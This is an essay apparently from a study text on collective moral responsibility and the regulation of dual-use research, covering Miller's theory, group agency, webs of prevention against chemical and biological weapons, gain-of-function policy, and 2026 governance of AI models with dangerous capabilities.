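Miller and Bossomaier say that subordinates may have diminished responsibility, and that people's contributions can vary greatly in size. They also say that some people who contribute to a large joint action are not really participants, because they were not aiming at its outcome. This is reasonable for the firm that supplies the institute's cages. It is harder to accept for a company with thousands of employees, many of whom work for the salary and give little thought to the company's goals. The less they care about those goals, the less they share in collective responsibility for the results, though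 they remain responsible for their own actions.

### Can a group itself be responsible?

Some philosophers think that a group can be responsible in its own right. Miller and Bossomaier name Margaret Gilbert (*On Social Facts*, 1989) and Christian List and Philip Pettit (*Group Agency*, 2011).

Gilbert thinks people form a "plural subject" when they jointly commit to doing something as a body. The group can then be to blame for what it does, but it doesn't follow that any particular member is. This explains how an animal researcher can say "we let the virus out" without admitting personal fault. An individualist like Miller can object that a commitment exists only in the minds of the people who made it, so there is nobody else to blame. Gilbert answers that a joint commitment is more than a sum of personal ones, because no member can cancel it alone, as they could a personal commitment.

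List and Pettit rely on a puzzle about voting. Suppose that a safety committee should approve a study only if the study is both valuable and safe, and its three members judge as follows:

| Member | Valuable? | Safe? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes separately on value and safety and draws its conclusion from those votes, it will approve a study that two of its three members think it should reject. List and Pettit infer that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members, and that an organised group can be an agent. They also worry that if we hold only individuals responsible, each may have a decent excuse, leaving too little responsibility for a serious harm.

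Miller and Bossomaier's account of voting suggests a reply. Shareholders who vote for different candidates still share the end that whoever gets the required number of votes joins the board. In the same way, all three committee members wanted the procedure to settle the matter, so they are jointly responsible for the approval. List and Pettit could object that it is unfair to blame B and C for a decision they thought wrong, when they only followed a procedure that seemed sensible.

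Miller's approach is better for deciding who should now act differently, because it focuses on the people who chose the procedure and could change it. It is less convenient for compensation. If harm from a leak is discovered thirty years later, everyone involved may have left, and we would naturally say that the institute still owes the victims something. Miller and Bossomaier can accept this as a legal claim, since they agree that institutions have legal responsibilities. They deny only that the institute is morally responsible over and above the people in it.

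### Collective knowledge and collective ignorance

Miller calls research joint epistemic action, meaning joint action whose end is knowledge. In the 2013 chapter he starts from Michael Polanyi, a scientist and philosopher who thought that scientists work together best when each freely chooses what to study and adjusts to what the others are finding. Miller adds that acquiring knowledge is something people do. Scientists decide to investigate a question, draw inferences and judge between possible answers, even if they can hardly help believing that litmus paper has turned blue when they see it happen.

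Scientific knowledge is collective partly because scientists depend on one another to confirm it. In Miller's example, a scientist can know that a drug cures cancer only if other scientists know it too, because they must first replicate the experiments. Miller also distinguishes knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. Fields such as synthetic biology combine the two, because their practitioners build things as well as describe them.

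If people choose to acquire knowledge, they can also choose to go without it. In the introduction to his 2018 book, Miller says we should, where possible, restrict potentially dangerous scientific knowledge, or perhaps not acquire it at all. He thinks, contrary to popular opinion, that there should be some collective scientific ignorance, "at least among members of the general population".

Restricting knowledge is very different from never acquiring it. If nobody does the research, everyone is equally ignorant, but if scientists do it and keep the results among themselves, everyone else has to trust them. This is a drawback on Miller's own account of knowledge, because outsiders cannot replicate an experiment whose details they cannot read. For example, the US advisory board on biosecurity at one point recommended publishing the bird flu research in a form that would not allow others to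 repeat the experiments.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

A recent case tests both policies. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact timing. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, do not have these weaknesses.

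The day before, the MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) had argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that responsible disclosure is essential when a finding could threaten systems already in use, particularly when people need time to fix them. But she opposes slowing down legitimate research. She says we cannot assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories, so a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar ones.

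These two positions are close, and the companies cite Goldwasser in support of their own testing. The sharper disagreement is with the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The companies did not mention a pause in their statement.

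A pause would mean not acquiring the knowledge. Goldwasser's argument against it is persuasive because the weaknesses have always been in the mathematics, and two companies found some independently. If both had stopped looking, the public would have been safe only until somebody less scrupulous found them. The fear of theft is a better reason for a pause, but it is also a reason for stronger security, which the companies say they have introduced.

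The case for restricting the findings is stronger. People who run vulnerable systems need to know that they should switch to the new standards, but they do not need instructions for an attack. The ignorance could also be temporary, since publishing the methods will do less harm once most systems have switched. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

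However, secrecy weakens the open inquiry and independent review that, as Goldwasser points out, have given cryptography much of its strength over decades. While the methods stay secret, outside cryptographers cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. Miller's claim about the general population helps little here, because the difficult question is which experts should see them. Goldwasser wants the laboratories and security agencies to work more closely with academic cryptographers, and that seems right. She has a commercial interest, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the companies developing the models have at least as strong an interest in continuing.

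### Why one party's restraint may achieve little

If two companies know of the same weakness and one publishes it, the other protects nobody by staying silent. This is a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interests and the combined result is worse for all. The 2013 chapter describes several such problems in dual-use research.

A firm that ought to abandon a dangerous experiment may go ahead because it expects a less scrupulous competitor to do the same. Its scientists may object, but as employees they often don't make the decision. University researchers feel a similar pressure from the competition for status and funding. States also compete, and want their own firms and universities to succeed. Miller also describes a kind of free riding, in which scientists in an authoritarian state read the open literature, share nothing in return and eventually get ahead.

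The nuclear industry is the clearest case, and Miller and Taebi devote a section of the book's nuclear chapter to its collective action problems. Its history shows how little one scientist can do alone to restrain others. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep research on nuclear chain reactions out of the journals, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway, which gave others much less reason to hold back. One scientist can also undo the restraint of many, as Abdul Qadeer Khan did when he largely established Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme after working for the company Urenco in the Netherlands.

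States are in a similar position. All might be better off without nuclear weapons, but each has reason to fear being the only one to give them up, which is the motive Smithson represents by *P* > *S*. In 2013 Miller wrote that states evidently cannot regulate themselves collectively, because no international law is enforceable against them. He concluded that we cannot necessarily rely on a government to regulate its own country's research adequately either, when that requires putting humanity's long-term interests ahead of the nation's.

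Miller's theory suggests that a physicist who joins a weapons programme is not excused by the fact that others would do the work anyway. He gives the example of five men who each stab a sixth man once and kill him. No single stab was necessary or sufficient for the death, yet each of the five is fully responsible for it, jointly with the others. Miller holds that scientists in weapons programmes are jointly and directly responsible for the existence of the weapons, and indirectly implicated if somebody uses them.

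But Miller also says that people may have only minimal responsibility when each is one of very many who make very small contributions over a long period. He mentions the scientists of the human genome project. A junior physicist in a weapons laboratory seems to fall somewhere between the genome scientists and the men with knives. Miller suggests that people who make small contributions can still be fully responsible, largely because they already had full institutional responsibility for the outcome. This explains why the laboratory's director would be fully responsible, but it leaves unclear how responsible the junior physicist is.

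A scientist who refuses to take part may avoid sharing in a wrong without preventing it. Prevention requires scientists in general to show restraint, and Miller says they should address the danger jointly, through education and regulation. Writing about pandemics, Miller and Bossomaier discuss how groups can do this. The usual proposals rely on a state to enforce rules or a market to make self-interest serve everyone. Miller and Bossomaier follow the political economist Elinor Ostrom in adding that communities can also make and enforce their own rules, partly because people care about fairness as well as their own advantage. That option matters for scientists who work in different countries, since no single government has authority over all of them.

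### Two views from 2026

Miller's theory begins with people's aims, and his later definition of dual use requires that the original researchers intend something good. In *When Intent Isn't Enough* (May 2026), the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones thinks a focus on researchers' intentions misses much of how risk arises. Research moves between fields, sectors and countries, and people adapt it in ways that are hard to predict. For example, the developers of digital contact tracing wanted to support public health during the COVID-19 pandemic, but their tools raised fears of long-term surveillance.

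Williams-Jones concludes that responsibility is distributed among researchers, institutions, funders and governments. None of them can oversee everything that happens to a piece of knowledge. We should therefore ask who can notice a risk at each stage, and whether they are able and willing to act on it.

Much of this is compatible with Miller, who also thinks governments and institutions share the problem. But Williams-Jones denies that distributing responsibility diminishes it, whereas Miller says it may be diminished when other people's actions come between the research and the harm. In 2013 he added that there may be no collective responsibility for a foreseeable outcome that is improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people. These are often the cases that worry Williams-Jones. The people involved in them may also not share any collective end, which makes it hard to describe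 what they do as a joint action.

Miller and Bossomaier's idea of a chain of institutional responsibility helps with some of them. Detectives establish who committed a crime and a jury then gives a verdict. Their tasks differ, but they share responsibility for a further end, that courts convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Researchers, funders and regulators could form a similar chain if they all aimed to prevent misuse. Where no such chain exists, it is more useful to start with Williams-Jones's question about who can notice the risk. Answering it does not establish whom to blame afterwards, and Miller's theory is better suited to that.

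In *The implicated scientist*, the AI researchers Alexandra Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) go further than either and describe their colleagues as "implicated subjects" in the harm that AI-enabled weapons do. This is Michael Rothberg's term for people who contribute to or benefit from an unjust system without controlling it or directly doing the harm. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia want researchers to recognise their position and use whatever influence it gives them, and do not mean the term as an accusation of guilt.

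Their evidence is mostly about money and institutional ties. They cite a study by Widder and colleagues of US Department of Defense calls for grant applications between 2007 and 2023, which found signs that even "basic" research was more likely to be funded if it matched the department's objectives. They also report that the potential value of the department's AI-related spending rose from $269 million to $4,323 million between 2022 and 2023. This evidence shows that the military influences AI research, but not how much any one researcher's work contributed to a weapon.

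Being implicated is much broader than being jointly responsible. On Miller's theory, an academic who improves image recognition but has no interest in drones does not participate in building them, because he or she does not share the builders' collective end. The academic may still have foreseeably given others the means to do harm. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia would count the same person as implicated merely for benefiting from the funding and status that the arms race brings. They also start from the belief that killing a human being is always a profound and irreparable harm. Miller accepts that some wars are justified, so he need not agree that researchers should avoid military work altogether.

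They are closer to Miller on what to do. They recommend refusing military funding where possible, but think resistance works best when people act together, through unions, petitions and strikes. They expect more of tenured professors than of junior researchers or international students, who have less power and more to lose. Miller and Bossomaier also accept that subordinates may have less responsibility.

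Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia's main example is Project Maven, a contract under which Google developed image analysis for American military drones. Google's workers campaigned against the contract and pressed the company not to renew it. They say this slowed Google's move towards military work. Some years later, workers at Google and Amazon began a similar campaign against both companies' cloud contracts with Israel's government and armed forces.

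## Regulation in chemistry, biology and AI

Miller thinks scientists should deal with dual-use dangers jointly, and the applied chapters of the 2018 book consider what that requires. In the chapter on the chemical industry, Miller and Feltes argue that many parties are responsible for managing the risks and can do so only with a "web of prevention", an integrated set of regulatory measures.

### Origins of the web

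The idea is older than Miller's book. Feakes, Rappert and McLeish (2007), in *A Web of Prevention*, trace it to Graham Pearson, who ran Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down. In 1993 Pearson wrote that no arms-control agreement was sure to be wholly effective, and proposed a "web of deterrence" that combined such agreements with export controls, protective measures, and a determined response to anyone who acquired or used the weapons.

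The International Committee of the Red Cross took up the idea in 2002, calling it a "web of prevention". It particularly wanted to reach life scientists, and compared the approach to fire prevention. Husbands (2014), in *Responsibilities or Requirements*, says the aim was a coordinated strategy bringing together the many communities whose help it needed.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of relying on one measure. It has no organisation to check whether states comply. States spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Feakes and colleagues say that international efforts during the 1990s had focused almost entirely on the convention, and that few people in any government had an overview of the other possible measures.

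### The chemical industry

One of several ways people can misuse chemistry is by applying knowledge that scientists developed for a good purpose. For example, research on dusting crops from the air also showed people how to spread chemical weapons.

The institute of the German chemist Fritz Haber is a more complicated case. Haber directed Germany's gas warfare in the First World War and often gets the blame for Zyklon B, the pesticide the Nazis later used to murder people in gas chambers. But Miller and Feltes argue in a note that one cannot link Haber's own work directly to the Zyklon products. They attribute Zyklon B to his employees and especially to Degesch, a company that succeeded his laboratory. If they are right, restraining Haber alone would not have been enough to prevent the development of Zyklon B.

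A state can also recruit people with useful skills or contacts. Miller and Selgelid noted in 2007 that Frans van Anraat, from the Netherlands, went to Iraq and helped Saddam Hussein's government produce mustard gas. Terrorists are another danger. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Miller mentions that ISIS has used chemical weapons in Iraq.

Feltes later wrote a doctoral thesis under Miller's supervision about attacks with toxic substances that anyone can buy in a hardware store. *CBRN Threats, Counter-Terrorism, and Collective Moral Responsibility* (Feltes 2021) sorts countermeasures into those that keep materials from terrorists, those that keep expertise from them, and those that help society recover from an attack. The table below extends this grouping to chemical weapons in general, using measures that Pearson, Feltes, and Miller and Selgelid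 discuss.

| Route to misuse | Measures | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| A state builds an arsenal | Treaty with inspections; sanctions | Governments, international inspectors |
| Someone buys or steals materials | Export controls, secure storage, reports of suspicious purchases | Customs officers, manufacturers, shops |
| Someone learns a method from papers or manuals | Limits on publication, removal of weapon manuals | Researchers, editors, internet companies |
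| A trained scientist helps a weapons programme | Education, codes of conduct, background checks | Universities, employers |
| An attack happens anyway | Protective equipment, medical care, emergency plans | Emergency services, citizens |

The last column shows why no single actor can manage the risk. Staff in a hardware store may notice a strange purchase that a government would not see, but they cannot sign a treaty or inspect a foreign factory.

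The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest single measure because, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has an international organisation that verifies compliance. Even so, the Assad government went on using chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013. The treaty also binds only states, so it could not restrain ISIS directly. Verification can also fail to settle the facts. Miller and Feltes point out that Iraq dismantled its chemical and biological programmes under United Nations supervision, and that others later said it had not.

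A web may fail because everybody expects somebody else to act. Feltes studied cooperation against terrorism, mainly in Germany, and found that most existing schemes had trouble because the groups involved, such as vendors and security agencies, could not tell what their own responsibilities were. Feltes therefore proposes a joint centre where all of them would assess the threat, agree on who does what, and make sure that each has the means to do it. This seems a necessary addition to the theory, because telling shopkeepers that they have a joint responsibility to prevent terrorism is of little use unless they know what to report and whom to call.

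### Scientific freedom

The book's chapter on the biological sciences has sections on scientific freedom in universities, on commercial firms and on regulation, all of which Miller had discussed with Selgelid in 2007. Miller and Selgelid start from a presumption in favour of research. They hold that knowledge is good in itself and a means to other goods such as health, and that freedom of inquiry is a human right, which universities protect as academic freedom. Scientific progress, including progress on defences against biological attack, arguably depends on that freedom too.

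Miller and Selgelid suggest that openness may help science advance, even though nuclear physics and trade secrets seem to show that science can advance without it. Nuclear physics, they reply, may ultimately have depended on work that Einstein and others published freely, and science might have advanced further with fewer restrictions. They do not think this settles whether to restrict science, because freedom can conflict with public health and neither should always take priority.

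They imagine that someone discovers a simple way to turn a microbe into one that spreads and kills like smallpox and has no treatment. They think scientists should keep the method from the public at least until a vaccine or treatment is widely available, and share it in confidence with the experts who would develop one. Ian Ramshaw, one of the scientists behind the mousepox experiment, objected that censorship comes too late because the literature already contains plenty of dangerous information. They answer that their imagined discovery may be more dangerous than anything published so far, and that information buried in the literature is less dangerous than a paper that points out its use as a weapon.

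Miller and Selgelid would restrict only what they call first-tier findings, those that people could apply directly to do harm, such as the mousepox result. Second-tier findings need much more research before anyone could misuse them. Removing the methods section from a paper will not always help, since an expert may need only the general idea. Under restrictions, scientists would also lose publications their careers depend on, so Miller and Selgelid suggest other rewards, such as payments or medals.

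Controls can harm public health too. Feakes and colleagues quote the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, who called controls on biological technologies "particularly foolish". He argued that if Western universities refuse to train Sudanese students in pathology, Sudan will lack capable public health services when a new virus appears there. This is a good argument against excluding people by nationality, but a weaker one against withholding a particular method.

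Commercial firms have less claim to this freedom, because academic freedom belongs to universities and a firm's main aim is usually profit. Miller and Selgelid add that firms often keep discoveries secret, which makes misuse by outsiders less likely but also prevents the public from judging how dangerous the work is. Ethics committees generally don't oversee private research as they do university research. Miller and Selgelid accept that free enterprise is an important social good but suggest that industry may need more oversight. For example, they say companies that synthesise viral genes should have to report requests involving organisms that could serve as WMDs.

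### The five options of 2007

Miller and Selgelid compared five systems of regulation, from self-governance to state control. The table shows how each would treat university research.

| Option | Who decides whether research goes ahead | Who decides on publication | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual autonomy | The researcher | Researcher and editor | None |
| 2. Institutional control | The university's biosafety committee | Researcher and editor | Physical safety and security |
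| 3. Institutional and governmental control | The university's biosafety committee | Researcher and editor | As in 2, plus licences, training and staff vetting |
| 4. Independent authority | Committees, subject to the authority | Committees, subject to the authority | Broadly as in 3 |
| 5. Government control | Committees, subject to the government | Committees, subject to the government | As in 3 |

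They reject individual autonomy, partly because of the history of unethical research, such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, and partly because scientists are not security experts. For example, the danger of publishing the mousepox paper depended largely on whether terrorists could obtain smallpox. Any details about stocks left over from the Soviet weapons programme were classified, so neither the scientists nor the editors could have known them. Scientists also have a career interest in publishing.

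The US National Research Council recommended in 2004 that scientists voluntarily govern themselves on publication. Miller and Selgelid offer the 2008 book version of their article as an alternative to the council's position. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (2018) likewise argues that professional self-governance is not enough to preserve biosecurity.

Miller and Selgelid reject the second option because it lacks compulsory training, licensing and vetting, and has no compensating advantage over the third. They reject government control because governments tend to overvalue security and to extend their own power. A government might also want dangerous research to continue in secret, and others could then suspect it of making weapons.

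In 2007 they found no decisive reason to prefer either of the remaining options, the third and fourth. The independent authority would include scientists, ethicists and security experts with the highest feasible clearance, so it would know things that a university committee does not. It would also be less exposed to conflicts of interest. However, it would cost money and reduce academic freedom, and scientists might avoid important subjects for fear that the authority would forbid publication after they had done the work.

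Briggle (2009), in *Tempting Fate*, reads the book version as leaning towards the independent authority and objects that the authority has no lay members, arguing that experts can become used to the idea of resurrecting a deadly virus, whereas a mechanic or a baker might notice that it is absurd. Briggle also doubts that the authority could easily stay independent, since somebody has to fund it. Both points are fair, but the lack of lay members is a reason to add them rather than to reject the authority.

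A more serious defect of the third option is that companies and government laboratories would decide for themselves which dual-use research to do and what to publish, although they would need licences and trained staff. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that private research needs more oversight because firms pursue profit. By Miller and Selgelid's own reasoning, the independent authority is the better choice for commercial research.

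### Gain-of-function policy in the United States

The US government has controlled gain-of-function research mainly by deciding what to fund. After the bird flu experiments, it froze funding for such work until 2017, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing proposals. In 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy that focuses most on experiments that could increase the pandemic potential of any pathogen.

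President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, went further. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also required agencies to suspend such federally funded work at least until a new policy was complete, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

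The order moves publicly funded research towards the fifth option, because the government decides directly what may continue. It largely does not cover research that companies fund themselves, although it calls for a strategy to do so.

### From biology to AI models

This gap is wider in AI. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) want to extend the framework for dual-use research of concern to language models. They acknowledge that the framework relies on public funding, which the main AI developers do not need, but still think the label would have political value because it would show that society takes the technology seriously.

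Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapt the seven categories of worrying experiment used by the US advisory board on biosecurity to language models. For example, the board's category for research that changes which hosts a pathogen can infect becomes a concern that cheap models increase the range of people who can carry out an attack. Research that makes a population more susceptible to disease becomes research that makes people more dependent on AI-generated content. They conclude that language-model research belongs under the framework, but they do not want to prohibit it. They recommend standard tests for deliberate abuse, attempts by independent testers to make models misbehave, hidden watermarks in machine-written text, and rules for sharing responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

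The recommendations on testing are sensible, but the categories are too broad. If growing reliance on chatbots is enough to qualify, almost all work on language models is research of concern, and the label no longer identifies what needs special care. Miller rejected the widest definition of dual use for the same reason. Many of the harms they list, such as disinformation and toxic language, also build up over large numbers of small acts, so the single-act condition of 2024 excludes them.

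Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), focus more narrowly on models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences. They want developers to test what a model can do instead of checking its answers against a list of forbidden pathogens. A list gives a clear rule but misses new organisms, and modern biotechnology often combines parts of several organisms. They would prioritize abilities that could help someone start a pandemic, because a transmissible disease spreads by itself, whereas a toxin does limited damage.

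Developers would run the tests before release and decide in advance which results call for which precautions. These might include leaving dangerous data out of training, limiting who can use the model, or submitting it to a government review. The surest way to find out whether a newly designed virus works is to make it, so Pannu and colleagues favour harmless substitute tasks that measure the same ability.

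This proposal fits Miller's concern with large-scale harm much better, and it treats a specific ability, not a whole technology, as the danger. Its weak point is enforcement. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of such models, had signed a voluntary promise to test for dangers, but it did not define the dangerous abilities. An American executive order had required developers to report the largest biological models to the government from 2023 until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

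### The arrangements of 2026

AI companies and the US government have since introduced several more safeguards. Comparing them with the web of prevention is an extrapolation from Miller's work.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The restriction closes one route to misuse, much as withholding a first-tier finding does, while still letting selected users benefit. But the company made the decision itself, as under the first option, and could reverse it. It also could not stop a competitor from releasing a similar model.

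Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that such restraint is too ad hoc. They say companies may be the first to notice a new ability, but experts on weapons and conflict must judge when it creates a real security risk. Miller and Selgelid said much the same about virologists. Herzog and colleagues propose a standing forum, similar to Feltes's joint centre, where developers and outside security experts would decide together which abilities need scrutiny or limits.

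Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing independence, especially if a company lets them work inside its laboratories, where they could see much more than a university committee could see of a company's work in 2007. Unlike Miller and Selgelid's independent authority, however, they can't decide whether a model is released, because the company still makes that choice. Evaluators who worked beside a company's staff every day could also start to think like colleagues. Miller and Feltes (2021), in *Collective responsibility and counter-terrorism*, similarly say that detectives and juries would compromise their common aim if they did not keep their roles separate. Evaluators would therefore need a right to publish what they find.

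The 2026 White House accord, which sets a deadline for outside audits, applies to several competitors at once. Shared commitments make restraint easier, because a careful company has less reason to fear that its rivals will skip the same precautions.

However, the accord is voluntary and leaves out other developers, including those in China. None of this amounts to licensing, which is part of both options that Miller and Selgelid prefer. Under licensing, a laboratory could lose its permission to do dangerous work.

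Safeguards at AI companies are also only one of several protections. Someone who gets dangerous biological instructions from a model still has to obtain materials, and may need to order genes from a supplier. In 2007 Miller and Selgelid proposed a duty to report suspicious orders, which would help even if the model came from a company that had signed no agreement. They thought such a duty would be feasible in the West but much harder to enforce in China and India, where firms were already doing much of the work.
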